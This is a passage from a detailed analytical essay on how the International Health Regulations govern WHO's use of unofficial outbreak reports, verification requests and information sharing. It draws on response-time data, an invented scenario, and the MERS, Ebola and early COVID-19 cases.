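This makes a false denial hard to deal with. A ministry can meet the deadline by replying within the hour that nothing unusual has happened. If it is lying, it has breached its duty to share the information it has, but WHO can show this only with evidence from elsewhere. A ministry that never replies has plainly broken Article 10.2, but the 2005 rules contained no penalty for silence and no mechanism for judging compliance.

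### The offer of help and what follows a refusal

Whenever WHO learns of a possible emergency, Article 10.3 requires it to offer to help the state assess how far the disease could spread, whether it might interfere with traffic and whether the control measures are adequate. WHO must make this offer whether or not the state has answered. The offer may include international experts to support on-site assessments, but the national authorities remain in charge, and the experts come only if the government agrees.

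If the state does not accept WHO's offer of collaboration, WHO "may" under Article 10.4 share the information it has with other states when the risk is large enough to justify it. WHO must take the state's views into account and keep encouraging it to accept. The amendments in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) changed "may" to "should".

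A state that ignores the offer has not accepted it, so WHO may share what it knows with other governments. But the article sets no deadline for accepting, and a ministry can say for days that it is considering the offer. It can also accept the offer and then delay the visas. Read literally, Article 10.4 would no longer apply once the state had accepted, and WHO would have to rely on its general power to inform states under Article 11. During the SARS epidemic, Article 10 would not have got WHO's team into Guangdong any sooner, but it would have given WHO a firmer legal basis for telling other governments what it had heard while it waited.

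WHO's nearest thing to a penalty is sharing what it knows with other governments. If they hear about a suspected haemorrhagic fever, they may close their borders, and the silent state could then suffer losses like India's in 1994. WHO can't control how severe these reactions are, and it has reason to hesitate before provoking them because it will need that state's health ministry to cooperate in the next outbreak.

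### Whether the state learns who reported

Under Article 9.1, WHO must make the information it receives available to states, and it may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified".

There are decent reasons for this rule. A ministry can investigate faster if it knows which hospital a report came from, and it can judge the report better if it knows who made it. Most unofficial reports in WHO's early years came from the press or from organisations, and a published story has no secret author to protect. The rule suits a doctor on the government's payroll much less well. Davies notes that Article 9 leaves confidentiality to WHO's judgement, and she calls for consistent and transparent guidelines on applying it. The article does not specify whether fear of dismissal justifies secrecy or only a threat to someone's safety does, or whether an informant has to ask for it. A doctor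 deciding whether to write to WHO therefore can't tell from the text whether their name would be kept secret, and later cases showed that the danger of reprisals was real.

The clause also binds only WHO. Articles 9 to 11 do not stop a government from looking for the informant, and the details that make a report credible, such as the ward, date or test result, may be enough to identify the sender.

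### What WHO may tell other governments and the public

Under the general rule in Article 11.1, WHO must send all states the information it has received under Articles 5 to 10 that they need to respond to a public health risk. It must do so as soon as possible and in confidence, and must also send the information to other intergovernmental organisations where appropriate. Article 11.3 requires WHO to consult the affected state about its intention to share. The state can object, but WHO does not need its consent.

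Article 11.2 contains an important exception. Unless the state that supplied the information agrees, WHO may not make certain information "generally available" to other states until at least one of these conditions holds:

- The Director-General has determined that the event is an emergency of international concern.
- WHO has confirmed that the infection or contamination has spread internationally.
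- There is evidence that control measures are unlikely to succeed, or that the state lacks the capacity to prevent further spread.
- The movement of travellers or goods that may be affected requires international controls immediately.

The word "generally" may leave room for a private warning to one neighbour, but the article does not settle this.

The exception covers official notifications under Article 6, consultations under Article 8 and reports about risks abroad under Article 9.2, but not the unofficial reports WHO receives under Article 9.1. If a ministry notifies WHO of an outbreak and a charity reports the same outbreak by email, WHO must temporarily withhold the ministry's notification but need not withhold the charity's email.

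This reading rests on the wording, and a government's lawyer could contest it. Under the last sentence of Article 9.1, WHO will use unofficial reports in accordance with the procedure in Article 11, and the lawyer could argue that this brings in the whole article, including the exception. But the exception names only the second paragraph of Article 9, which would be strange if its drafters had wanted to cover the first as well. WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), a draft that the chair of the negotiations issued in January, already has the same list under different article numbers, so the omission was not a last-minute slip.

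The distinction also makes sense as an incentive to report, because a state that comes forward gets some control over who hears its news. If it says nothing, WHO is free to circulate what others have reported. It is unclear how much a health minister would value this protection, since it ends as soon as one of the conditions holds and does not apply to newspapers.

The text can be read either way on whether the exception covers a state's answer to a verification request. WHO receives the answer under Article 10, which the exception does not mention, so WHO could apparently pass it on. But Article 10.2 also calls for information in the context of an assessment under Article 6, and a state could claim that this part of its answer should be protected like a notification.

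The last step is informing the public. Under Article 11.4, WHO may publish protected information after making it available to states, if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative and independent account. No equivalent clause covers unofficial reports. WHO sends these to governments in confidence, which suggests that it should not publish them, although the person who made the report can.

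### When a state finds a risk that comes from abroad

Article 9.2 makes the affected state's neighbours and trading partners another source of information for WHO. A state that receives evidence of a health risk outside its territory that could spread disease internationally must, as far as practicable, inform WHO within 24 hours. The duty applies when people, disease-carrying animals or insects, or contaminated goods have carried the risk across a border. If the rule had existed in early 2003, Canada and Singapore would have had to report the SARS cases that travellers brought from Hong Kong.

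These reports come from governments, but the IHR class them as "other reports" because they do not come from the state where the risk arose. WHO can use one as grounds for a verification request. The grounds are probably strong, because a ministry can dismiss a rumour about its hospitals more easily than a positive test on its own citizen in a foreign capital. The hold-back rule applies to such reports, but an imported case is itself evidence of international spread, and WHO may share the report widely once it has confirmed that evidence.

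### The negotiations of 2004 and 2005

In January 2004 WHO circulated an interim draft of the new rules. Consultations in all six WHO regions followed between March and July, and 46 member states sent written comments, by WHO's count.

WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004), written soon after SARS, gives little sign that governments fought over unofficial sources. It names no states, and its list of key issues does not include the use of unofficial reports. The worries about sovereignty it records are largely about WHO teams entering a country. Many states agreed that teams should enter only with the country's consent, as they already did, and some thought that WHO could follow accepted international practice where no national authority existed. Several wanted WHO to seek support or compensation for states that had lost money because they reported an outbreak openly. Articles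 9 to 11 as adopted contain neither the exception for countries without a government nor any compensation.

The chair's draft of January 2005 supports the same conclusion. The chair put square brackets around passages that particularly needed more discussion, such as the 24- or 48-hour deadline for official notifications. The articles on unofficial reports and verification had no brackets. A footnote cited the Assembly's 2003 request that WHO take such reports into account.

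Even so, these articles changed considerably before the negotiators agreed on a final text in May.

| Subject | Draft of January 2005 | Text adopted in May 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Before WHO acts on an unofficial report | It consults the state | It consults the state and attempts to obtain verification |
| Source of the report | No provision | WHO may keep it confidential only where "duly justified" |
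| The state's information on the event | Due as soon as possible | Due within 24 hours |
| After the state declines WHO's offer | WHO may share what it knows | WHO may share if the magnitude of the risk justifies it, taking the state's views into account |
| WHO's messages to other states | No mention of confidence | In confidence |
| Risks found abroad | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours, as far as practicable |

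The questioned state gained the most from these changes. It would usually learn who had reported on it, and WHO would need a stronger reason to inform others and would do so in confidence. In return, the state had to provide its information within a day. Governments had accepted that WHO could use unofficial reports and bargained over the terms.

Neither text identifies who asked for which change, so neither shows that any particular government opposed the use of unofficial sources or confidentiality for informants. The confidentiality clause looks like a compromise between states that wanted to know who was reporting on them and states that wanted people to keep reporting, but this is a guess from its wording.

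In a related dispute, the United States wanted states to give WHO information and samples if they had evidence of a deliberate release of a biological, chemical or radioactive agent. Brazil and Iran wanted to delete this provision. The resulting Article 7 doesn't mention deliberate releases or samples. It requires a state to share all relevant public health information about an unexpected or unusual event, whatever its origin, that may constitute an emergency of international concern.

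### An invented case, hour by hour

Suppose a medical charity runs a clinic in a border province of Velia, an invented country. At 9 a.m. on a Monday (hour 0), one of its doctors emails WHO to report that eleven people in two villages, two of them nurses, have died within nine days with fever and bleeding. Malaria tests at the clinic were negative, and nobody has tested for anything else. A weekly market nearby draws traders from Morova, the neighbouring country. The doctor asks WHO not to name the charity, which works in Velia on a government permit.

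WHO's staff spend the morning assessing the report. They look up earlier outbreaks in the province and telephone another aid organisation, which has also heard of deaths in one of the villages. The nurses' deaths suggest that the disease passes from person to person, and traders could carry it across the border. The event may be an emergency of international concern, so WHO has to request verification. The staff decide that the risk to the charity's permit justifies keeping the charity's name confidential. The charity runs the only clinic for many miles, so anyone who reads about the malaria tests will know where they came from. WHO therefore leaves the tests out of its request, which makes the request slightly less useful to Velia.

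At hour 6, WHO sends the request to Velia's national focal point. Velia has 24 hours to respond, until hour 30, which is 3 p.m. on Tuesday.

In the first version of the story, Velia answers. The duty officer acknowledges the request at hour 8 and telephones the provincial health office, which knows of six deaths and has attributed them to malaria. By hour 28 a district team has counted 14 deaths. The focal point sends WHO this figure and says that the cause is unknown and samples are on their way to the capital. Velia has met both deadlines without a diagnosis. WHO offers to help with the assessment, and the ministry accepts two epidemiologists.

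Morova needs to know about the deaths before the next market day. WHO consults Velia and, at hour 34, tells all states in confidence that it is following up unexplained deaths near the border. It gives the charity's figure of 11 deaths but leaves out Velia's figure of 14, because it is unsure whether the hold-back rule protects an answer to a verification request.

Velia must also decide whether to notify the event officially. If its 48 hours for assessment began when WHO's request arrived, they end at hour 54, and any notification is due by hour 78 at the latest. Velia notifies at hour 50 and includes its first laboratory results, which WHO may not yet make generally available. At hour 70 a hospital in Morova admits a trader with the same symptoms, and Morova reports him to WHO the next morning. Once WHO has confirmed that the infection has crossed the border, it may share Velia's results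 too. If Morova closes the crossing without a recommendation from WHO, it must inform WHO within 48 hours, but Velia gets no compensation for the lost trade.

In the second version, Velia refuses to cooperate. The duty officer acknowledges the request at hour 8, but the interior ministry has troops in the province and wants no foreigners there. Velia has provided no information by hour 30, which puts it in breach of Article 10.2. WHO repeats its question and offers to send experts. At hour 36 the health ministry replies that the deaths are an internal matter and that it needs no help.

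WHO has now tried to obtain verification, and Velia has declined its offer. WHO must still judge whether the risk is large enough to justify telling other states. Velia argues that 11 deaths in a poor province are nothing unusual, but the nurses' deaths and the market suggest otherwise. WHO tells the ministry what it intends to send, considers its objections and renews the offer. At hour 42, WHO informs all other states in confidence about the reported deaths, noting that Velia has not confirmed them. Morova can now alert its hospitals and watch for patients at the market.

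WHO can do little more inside Velia. It has no samples and no right to visit the villages. It can consult Velia about whether the event is an emergency of international concern, and if they do not agree within 48 hours, the Director-General can decide after hearing a committee of experts. Velia can't block this decision, but the experts would have little evidence except one email, a second-hand account and whatever Morova has found.

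Velia could have obstructed WHO more effectively by appearing to cooperate. The ministry could have replied at hour 10 that it had looked into the deaths and found malaria, and accepted WHO's experts in principle while their visas were pending. It would then have met every deadline, and WHO could not have treated its offer as refused. The only evidence against the ministry would have come from a doctor whom WHO had promised not to name.

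## From 2007: how states answered, and what happened to people who reported

Few real governments have refused WHO as openly as the invented Velia did. Since the revised rules came into force in June 2007, most governments that WHO questioned have answered, though often late. Some of the people behind the unofficial reports faced worse consequences for speaking than those governments did for their delays.

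### From 60,000 items to 35 events

WHO now looks for outbreaks every day of the year, at headquarters and in all six regional offices, according to *Global public health intelligence*, an overview of its practice. Its main screening tool is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), an online system that WHO developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. EIOS gathers articles from news sites and other public sources and sorts them by subject, and analysts decide which ones to examine more closely. It does broadly the same job as GPHIN did in 1997 and is likewise limited to published news.

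Very little of this material leads to anything. Hamblion, in *IHR Operational Processes*, a 2023 presentation on the work of WHO's intelligence unit, gives these averages for a single month:

| Stage | Monthly average |
|---|---|
| Items scanned | 60,000 |
| Relevant signals | 1,000 |
| Signals highlighted for WHO's emergency programme | 40 |
| New events | 35 |
| Rapid risk assessments | 5 |

A rapid risk assessment is WHO's own judgement of how dangerous an event is and how well the country can control it. Staff at headquarters, the regional office and the country office write it together from whatever information they have. It is not public, though WHO may share it with the state concerned.

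The stages of this funnel don't fit together quite as neatly as they appear to in the table. Thirty-five new events a month make 420 a year, close to the 471 that WHO entered in its event database in 2020. That database includes events that governments notified themselves, so some of the 35 probably never passed through the 60,000 scanned items. The 60,000 figure also depends on what counts as an item. GPHIN alone picked up more than 18,000 items a day in 2003, or over half a million a month, and WHO probably doesn't read less of the world's news today than it did then.

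The funnel has no stage for verification requests, but two regional offices have published some figures. In 2014 the office for the Americas picked up 29 unofficial reports, judged 18 of them potentially important to other countries, and questioned governments about those 18, according to WHO's *Acute public health events assessed by the Alert and Response Operations teams* (2015). In 2017 it questioned governments about 37 of 56. Staff therefore dropped about a third of the reports that had passed the first screening.

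WHO also has to decide whom to tell. Other governments learn of an event through the Event Information Site, a restricted website for national focal points that serves the same purpose as the emailed list of the 1990s. Hamblion notes that WHO first sends the text to the affected state's focal point for an accuracy check. *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* (Lata, Saad Duque and colleagues, 2024), by WHO staff, describes how WHO chooses events for its public page, Disease Outbreak News. An event generally goes on the restricted site first. WHO then considers whether the country needs foreign help, whether the public is likely to be interested, and whether the news is already out. Hamblion estimates that between 10 and 50 people work on each public report.

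Lata and colleagues concede that collecting details from national authorities can delay publication, and that sensitive or hard-to-verify events may take longer. These are often the events a government would prefer to keep quiet. WHO can meanwhile release urgent news in other ways, such as a press conference, but its most authoritative public account of an outbreak still relies heavily on the cooperation of the affected country's government.

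### What the event database shows

WHO's regional offices for Africa, the Americas and Europe publish joint yearly reports based on the event database. The edition covering 2020 (WHO, 2022) counts 7,321 events worldwide from 2001 to 2020. WHO classed 5,013 of them (68%) as substantiated, meaning that it had confirmed a hazard or an unusually high number of cases. Another 1,127 (15%) were not outbreaks, and WHO discarded 500 (7%) because it expected no international risk. It classed 341 (5%) as unverifiable. The other 340 had no final classification.

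The 68% covers more than rumours, so it does not show what share of rumours proved true. The database also includes official notifications, which are nearly always real events, as well as events for which a country asked for WHO's help and some that WHO entered because they might damage its own reputation. Regions also keep records differently. WHO's African office does not enter every verification request, and it is more likely to leave out requests about events that turned out not to be real. As a result, 84% of the African entries are substantiated, compared with 57% in the Americas.

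The 341 unverifiable events are the database's closest measure of how often governments did not answer. WHO uses this label when neither the focal point nor any other national authority supplies information, despite WHO's best efforts. Unverifiable events make up 5% of all events, or 6% if the 1,689 substantiated events that governments reported first are left out. Both shares are low for a rule that carries no penalty, but they don't count successful denials, which the database would record as "no outbreak" or "discarded".

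WHO was the initial source for 3,324 of the substantiated events, or 66%, and national authorities for the other 34%. WHO's share is close to the 71% of first reports that unofficial sources supplied in the late 1990s, but the period includes more than six years before states had any duty to name a focal point. From 2007 to 2020, national authorities were the initial source for an average of 43% of each year's substantiated events.

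The label "WHO" also covers many government reports. In Africa, focal points generally write to WHO's country office, which passes the report to the regional office, and the database tends to record WHO as the source. About 82% of the African events carry this label, and they make up roughly four in ten of the 3,324. The share of African events first reported by governments fell sharply in 2015, which WHO attributes to a likely change in record-keeping.

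The Americas provide a better series because the regional office records government reports directly. National authorities were the first source for 36% of substantiated events in 2007–2011 and 50% in 2012–2017. Governments in the region seem to have become more forthcoming under the new rules. They may have expected WHO to hear the news anyway, or they may have had better surveillance and a focal point who knew whom to call. The figures are consistent with both explanations. In 2012–2017, up to ten years after notification became binding, WHO still first learned of about half of the region's substantiated events from someone other than the national authorities.

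Most confirmed events are never posted on the restricted website. In the joint report on 2019, WHO (2020) counts 410 substantiated events that year and 65 postings about new events on the site. After a government answers, therefore, WHO usually records the event in a database without warning anyone. This is to be expected if most events are small, but it also means that other governments see only a fraction of what WHO has asked about.

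### How quickly governments answered

The joint reports also give the time that focal points took to answer verification requests, but only for the Americas and Europe.

| Year | Americas: answered within 24 hours | Americas: no answer | Europe: answered within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4 of 18 (within 48 hours) | not given | 26 of 33 (within 48 hours) |
| 2015 | 52% or 54% | not given | not given |
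| 2016 | 28% or 33% | not given | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| 2017 | 14 of 37 (38%) | not given | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| 2018 | 14 of 36 (39%) | 1 | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| 2019 | 20 of 47 (43%) | 2 | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| 2020 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 4 | 15 of 17 (88%) |

Two figures are given for 2015 and for 2016 because WHO (2018), the report on 2017, has higher rates for those years than later editions do. The same report gives the 2017 rate as 38% in one place and 36% in another, and later editions give 34%. WHO warns that it updates and cleans the database, so small changes are normal. In both sets of figures, the rate in the Americas falls steeply after 2015 and then slowly recovers.

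The Americas reports for 2018 to 2020 also count late answers. WHO sent 125 requests in those three years. Focal points answered 60 of them (48%) within 24 hours, 13 in the next 24 hours and 45 later still. They never answered seven (6%). Governments in the region thus missed the deadline about half the time, but they nearly always replied eventually. Such delays matter a good deal when a disease spreads as fast as SARS did.

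An answer can count as late in these tables without breaching the rules. WHO's report on 2018 (WHO 2020) defines a response as information that allows an informed risk assessment. Article 10.2 requires less than that within 24 hours, so a focal point that promptly passed on what little it knew could have met its legal duty and still been counted as late. The bird flu rumours of 2004 suggest that WHO's standard is hard to meet in a day.

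WHO does not know why so many answers are late. The report on 2018 calls for a better understanding of the barriers that focal points face, even though some could by then reach WHO by text and instant message. The regional office for the Americas also regularly tests whether it can reach its 35 focal points by telephone and email. Some delay is probably technical, and some may come from officials who need a minister's permission before they write to WHO. The published figures do not show whether a focal point was waiting for a test result or for permission.

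European governments look much more punctual, but the comparison is rough. In 2014 the European office asked focal points about 33 events, but only 16 of the 42 events it recorded that year had come from sources other than a focal point. Governments had therefore reported at least 17 of the 33 events themselves, and a ministry has little reason to hesitate over questions about those. The numbers are also so small that four governments taking more than a day to reply lowered the rate to 67% in 2018.

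The 2020 figures for Europe in WHO's report may actually be those for 2019. They match the 2019 figures exactly, including the two answers that took more than 48 hours, and the next sentence in the report still compares 2019 with 2018. The numbers are small enough that the match could be chance, but someone may also have copied the paragraph from the previous report.

The 62% in the Americas is the highest rate WHO had recorded there, but WHO thinks the urgency of the pandemic probably made governments answer faster. COVID-19 accounted for 75 of the region's 123 substantiated events in 2020. Ministries also had less to hide when nearly every country had the same disease. At the 2019 rate, focal points would have answered about 18 of the 42 requests in time, about eight fewer than they did. Unanswered requests rose from two in 2019 to four in 2020.

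Later figures are harder to interpret. Hamblion reports that in 2022 WHO received 66% of responses to verification requests "in 24-48hrs". This could mean that they arrived within 48 hours or on the second day, after the deadline. The figure is also a share of responses, so it leaves out requests that got none. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the Director-General's yearly report to the Assembly, mentions continued delays in notification and verification in 2023 but gives no rates.

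The largest gap is geographical. WHO could not calculate response times for Africa because the office there had recorded too few of its requests. The other three regional offices, for the Eastern Mediterranean, South-East Asia and the Western Pacific, take no part in the joint reports. The series therefore has no response times for Guinea, Saudi Arabia or China, which WHO questioned about Wuhan in January 2020. By subtraction, WHO was the first source for roughly three quarters of the substantiated events in the three regions that take no part, so its questions matter a great deal there.

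WHO has acknowledged that its power is limited when governments are slow. Its report on 2019 states that there are "no effective IHR enforcement mechanisms" anywhere in the world and calls for them to be developed urgently.

### Ali Zaki and a new virus in Jeddah

In June 2012 a 60-year-old man with pneumonia entered a private hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. His kidneys failed, and he died eleven days later. Ali Mohamed Zaki, an Egyptian virologist who worked at the hospital, could not match the infection to any of the usual viruses. He sent a sample to the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, where scientists confirmed that it contained a previously unknown coronavirus related to the one that causes SARS. The disease was later named Middle East respiratory syndrome, or MERS.

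On 20 September ProMED, the email list that had carried the question about Guangzhou in 2003, published a note by Zaki announcing the find. A London hospital was then treating a man from Qatar who had severe, unexplained pneumonia and had recently visited Saudi Arabia. British scientists found a coronavirus in his samples that was almost identical to Zaki's. The United Kingdom informed WHO on 22 September, and WHO made the news public the next day.

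WHO acted about as fast as it could once it had the British report of an imported case. But the British scientists knew what to compare their virus with because Zaki had published his finding where any doctor could read it. If he had reported it to WHO in confidence, WHO would have had to ask the Saudi government about it first, and the London hospital might have waited longer for an explanation.

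Zaki lost his post and returned to Egypt within weeks. He said that the Saudi health ministry had pressured the hospital to get rid of him. Saudi officials replied that he had sent a patient's sample abroad without permission and should have gone to the ministry first.

Their complaint was at least partly genuine. A government that learns of a new virus from a public mailing list has lost time in which it could have traced the patient's contacts. The officials also said that the terms on which the Dutch laboratory shared the virus had slowed testing in Saudi Arabia. The laboratory denied this, but WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, criticised such arrangements before the World Health Assembly in May 2013. Still, none of this required Zaki to lose his job. The ministry could have thanked him for the diagnosis and raised the question of samples with the hospital.

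The IHR did not protect Zaki, because its clause on source confidentiality covers people who report to WHO, and he had signed a public message. Even a private report might not have hidden his identity for long, since few people in Jeddah could have found such a patient's samples suspicious and had them tested for a new coronavirus.

WHO then had to work with the ministry that had objected to Zaki. It needed case reports, samples and access to hospitals, and in June 2013 it took part in a joint mission to Saudi Arabia with the government's agreement. The government reported cases regularly, but not all of them. In June 2014, after a change of health minister, the ministry reviewed its own records and added 113 cases from the previous two years, which brought the total to 688 cases and 282 deaths. About one case in six had been missing from the count. A doctor elsewhere in the kingdom who noticed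 in 2013 that the official figures were too low would have known what had happened to Zaki.

### Médecins Sans Frontières and Ebola in Guinea

In Guinea, everyone admitted there was an outbreak but disagreed about its size. On 10 March 2014, hospitals and health officials in the south-east alerted the health ministry to a cluster of deaths with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. Two days later they alerted the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which was already working in the area. By then the disease had been spreading for about three months. A laboratory in France identified Ebola on 21 March, and on 23 March WHO announced that Guinea had notified it of 49 cases and 29 deaths. Until then, the government had done what the IHR required.

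On 31 March MSF warned that the epidemic was unlike any seen before, because the cases were scattered over several distant places, including the capital, Conakry. A WHO spokesman answered the next day that the outbreak was still relatively small. Both were defensible. Guinea had reported a little over 120 suspected cases, and earlier Ebola outbreaks had passed 400. But the earlier ones had mostly stayed in one area, where a few teams could trace everyone who had been exposed, and the scattering of cases would make this epidemic so much harder to stop.

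MSF had staff treating patients, while WHO had the government's figures and its own staff in the country. MSF's long experience with Ebola made it about as good an unofficial source as WHO could hope for. WHO already knew Ebola was in Guinea but had to decide whose account of its extent to believe. The rules on verification give little help with that, since they treat the enquiry as finished once the state has answered.

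New cases in Guinea fell during April, and for a few weeks the more hopeful view looked right. Cases then rose again in Guinea and spread through Sierra Leone and Liberia. In June MSF declared the epidemic out of control. WHO declared an emergency of international concern on 8 August, more than four months after MSF's first warning. By then there had been around 1,800 cases and 960 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

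Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that senior WHO staff had discussed an emergency declaration in June and worried that it could anger the affected countries and damage their economies. India's experience in 1994 had shown that the economic worry was reasonable. But the Director-General did not need Guinea's consent to declare an emergency, and by June WHO had excellent unofficial reports. WHO was unwilling to act on them against the wishes of three governments whose help it needed.

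MSF suffered much less than Zaki. In early April a crowd in the town of Macenta, who believed that foreigners had brought the disease, attacked its treatment centre, and MSF temporarily withdrew its staff. The attackers were frightened residents, not the government, so the attack was not punishment for reporting. In May Guinean media reported that the president had complained that MSF was spreading panic to raise money. This complaint is unlikely to have increased the residents' trust in the charity.

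A large foreign organisation can survive such treatment because it has its own money and press office, and Guinea could not have replaced the organisation's Ebola wards. Zaki's employer could dismiss him, and his right to live in Saudi Arabia depended on his work. The risk of reporting therefore falls most heavily on local doctors and nurses, who are also the most likely to see the first patients.

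### A right to receive reports, but none to send them

Davies argues in a 2017 article that the IHR entitle WHO to receive reports from people outside government but give those people no right to send them. A state that joined the IHR accepted that WHO may question it because of a doctor's email, but it did not promise not to retaliate against the doctor.

If a nurse has a right to tell WHO about a cluster of deaths, her government has a duty not to dismiss, prosecute or expel her for doing so. The IHR say only, in Article 3, that states must implement the rules with full respect for people's dignity, human rights and fundamental freedoms. One could argue that punishing an informant violates this article, but it doesn't mention reporting, and the nurse would have no body to complain to. General human rights law doesn't fill the gap either. The International Covenant on Civil and Political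 Rights protects the freedom to pass on information across borders, but it lets states restrict that freedom to protect public health, and Saudi Arabia has never joined it.

Zaki's case supports Davies's argument, although a right to send reports to WHO might not have protected him. He wrote to a public mailing list, and the official complaint was about the sample he had sent abroad. The right would have had to cover public statements and perhaps also exchanges between laboratories, which governments have legitimate reasons to regulate. States would accept a narrower right more easily, but a ministry that wanted to punish someone could usually find a different offence.

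The most serious objection is that WHO needs access, samples and case counts from the governments it would have to confront. If it publicly sided with a dismissed virologist, the ministry might stop sharing data on the virus he had found, and people could die. Governments are also a major source of first reports, and by 2012–2017 they were the first to report about half of the substantiated events in the Americas. WHO would be foolish to risk all this for a principle it cannot enforce.

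This objection explains why WHO is a poor defender of informants, but they may still need protection. The cooperation WHO wants to protect is less valuable when nobody can contradict the ministry, as the 113 missing Saudi cases suggest. WHO could easily offer some protection. It could keep every private informant's name confidential unless the person agreed otherwise, and publish the criteria for any exception. These steps would be close to the consistent guidelines Davies asks for. They wouldn't help people who speak in public, but a doctor would at least know what to expect before writing to WHO.

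Governments in the Americas left only seven of 125 questions unanswered, but this doesn't count against Davies or show that the system works without special protection for the people who report. The response rates cover only cases where WHO already had a report and had decided to ask about it. If a nurse who had read about Zaki kept quiet about an outbreak she saw, WHO would never ask about it, and the database would have no record of it. The response rates, whether high or low, therefore don't show how many people kept quiet.

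If anything, the slow answers strengthen her case. In 45 of the 125 cases, WHO waited more than two days for useful information from the government. Until then it had to rely on other people, including the person who had sent the first report, who might be able to supply a case count or name a second hospital. WHO also has to rely on them when a government answers promptly but falsely.

How often WHO depends on people like Zaki is unknown. The joint reports sort the first sources of events into only two groups, national authorities and "WHO and other sources". The second group includes newspaper articles found by EIOS, telephone calls from charities, private emails from doctors and, in Africa, ministries' own messages to the local WHO office. The reports also do not record what happened to anyone who supplied information. WHO could at least find out how often it depends on such people by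 adding a category to its database.

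## From 2020: COVID-19, the amended rules and recent tests

WHO's database rarely shows where a first report came from or exactly what WHO asked. Later inquiries reconstructed both for WHO's request to China at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The fullest account is the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021). WHO's Director-General set up the Panel after the World Health Assembly asked for a review in May 2020. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, led it with Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The Panel read WHO's internal correspondence and interviewed people in China and elsewhere who had dealt with the outbreak.

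### The first signal from Wuhan

On 30 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, a city in central China, sent its hospitals two urgent notices linking cases of pneumonia of unknown origin to the Huanan Seafood Market. The notices leaked online the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. On the morning of 31 December the Chinese business publication Finance Sina ran a story about one of them.

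WHO learned of the outbreak that day by three routes. Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control saw press reports of it and emailed WHO to ask for more information. ProMED posted a machine translation of the Finance Sina story on its website, and WHO's screening system, EIOS, picked up the post and alerted headquarters. In the afternoon the Wuhan commission published a bulletin on its website describing 27 cases. WHO's office in China found the bulletin and told the regional office in Manila.

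The first signal was therefore a newspaper story based on a leaked official document. WHO's software had once missed news that appeared only in Chinese, but this time a rough translation was enough to get the story to Geneva within hours.

The bulletin is harder to classify because a public authority issued it, but addressed it to the public. In its first timeline of the pandemic, since archived, WHO (2020) said that the Wuhan commission "reported" the cluster. In the revised timeline, WHO (2020) says that its country office "picked up" a statement from the commission's website. A report by the Republican minority on the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) used this change against China, which had claimed to have notified WHO on 31 December. According to the report, China temporarily withdrew that claim. The report is partisan, but neither the revised timeline nor the Panel lists a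 notification from Beijing on that day. A notice on a city's website does not satisfy a state's duty to notify WHO, even if WHO reads it at once.

### Three requests and an answer

Headquarters told the China office on 31 December to seek verification, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 1 January the regional office formally asked the Chinese authorities for information about the cluster. On 2 January WHO's representative in China wrote to the National Health Commission, the country's health ministry, to repeat the request and offer help. On 3 January, by the Panel's account, WHO requested verification under Article 10. Chinese officials met the China office that day for a technical briefing and gave it initial information about 44 cases, at the meeting and by email.

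China answered about two days after the first request and less than a day after the request under Article 10, so whether it met the 24-hour limit depends on which request the limit is counted from. Michael Ryan, who ran WHO's emergency programme, favoured counting from the Article 10 request. According to the South China Morning Post, he said in July 2020 that the Chinese authorities had contacted WHO immediately once it asked for verification. He also said that countries have 24 to 48 hours to verify an event, which is longer than the 24 hours in Article 10.

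The Panel does not explain why WHO waited until the third day to invoke the article. WHO may have thought a less formal question was more likely to get a friendly reply, and 1 January was a public holiday. But WHO decides when the state's deadline starts, and by waiting it gave China two extra days, so a table that counted response times from 3 January would make China's answer look prompt.

*The World Health Organization was born as a normative agency*, a history of WHO's legal work, lists a delay in reporting to WHO among China's failures. The dates do not clearly establish such a delay. If Beijing first heard of the cluster on 31 December, it had three days, until 3 January, to assess the event and notify WHO. It may have heard earlier, in which case the deadline was earlier too. The case against China is much stronger on what it told WHO than on when it first did so.

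WHO was also slow to share the news. On 2 January it told its partners in a network of public health agencies, laboratories and charities. It announced the cluster on Twitter on 4 January, a day before it officially alerted all governments through its restricted website. Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced by 1 January that they would screen travellers. Article 9 did not require WHO to wait for China's answer, and by the evening of 2 January WHO could have argued that it had consulted China and tried to get verification.

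### What the answer left out

WHO recorded the information it received on 3 January as concerning a viral pneumonia "of unknown cause". The day before, the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the entire genome of the virus. Doctors in the city had sent a patient's sample to a private laboratory as early as 24 December, and the Panel writes that commercial sequencing detected signs of a new coronavirus similar to the one that causes SARS. WHO could not announce until 9 January that the Chinese authorities had identified a new coronavirus. The first full sequence became public on 11 January, and laboratories elsewhere could then begin to build tests.

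The officials at the briefing may not have known about a result that an institute had obtained the day before, so this doesn't prove that they lied. Article 10 does not specify whether a finding is "available" once a laboratory has it or only once the ministry does, so a state that wants to delay can be slow to collect results from its own laboratories.

The answer was also misleading on whether the disease spread between people. In its first public notice, on 5 January, WHO passed on the Chinese investigators' view that there was no evidence of significant transmission between people and that no health workers had fallen ill. The Panel found that there were already signs of such transmission by the end of December. A woman who had visited the market fell ill, and her husband and son, who had not been there, had similar chest scans. On 14 January WHO told reporters that limited transmission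 between people was "certainly possible", but tweeted the same day that Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence of it. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on national television that people were infecting one another and that health workers were among the patients.

On 15 January, WHO's country office agreed a visit to Wuhan with the authorities. WHO got a fuller list of cases the next day, and the first team arrived on 20 January. WHO gained access far more quickly than in 2003, when it waited until April for permission to visit Guangdong. But 17 days passed between China's answer and its public confirmation that the disease could spread between people. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, concludes that information about the cases was not available quickly enough, and that some of the rules on sharing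 it are too vague.

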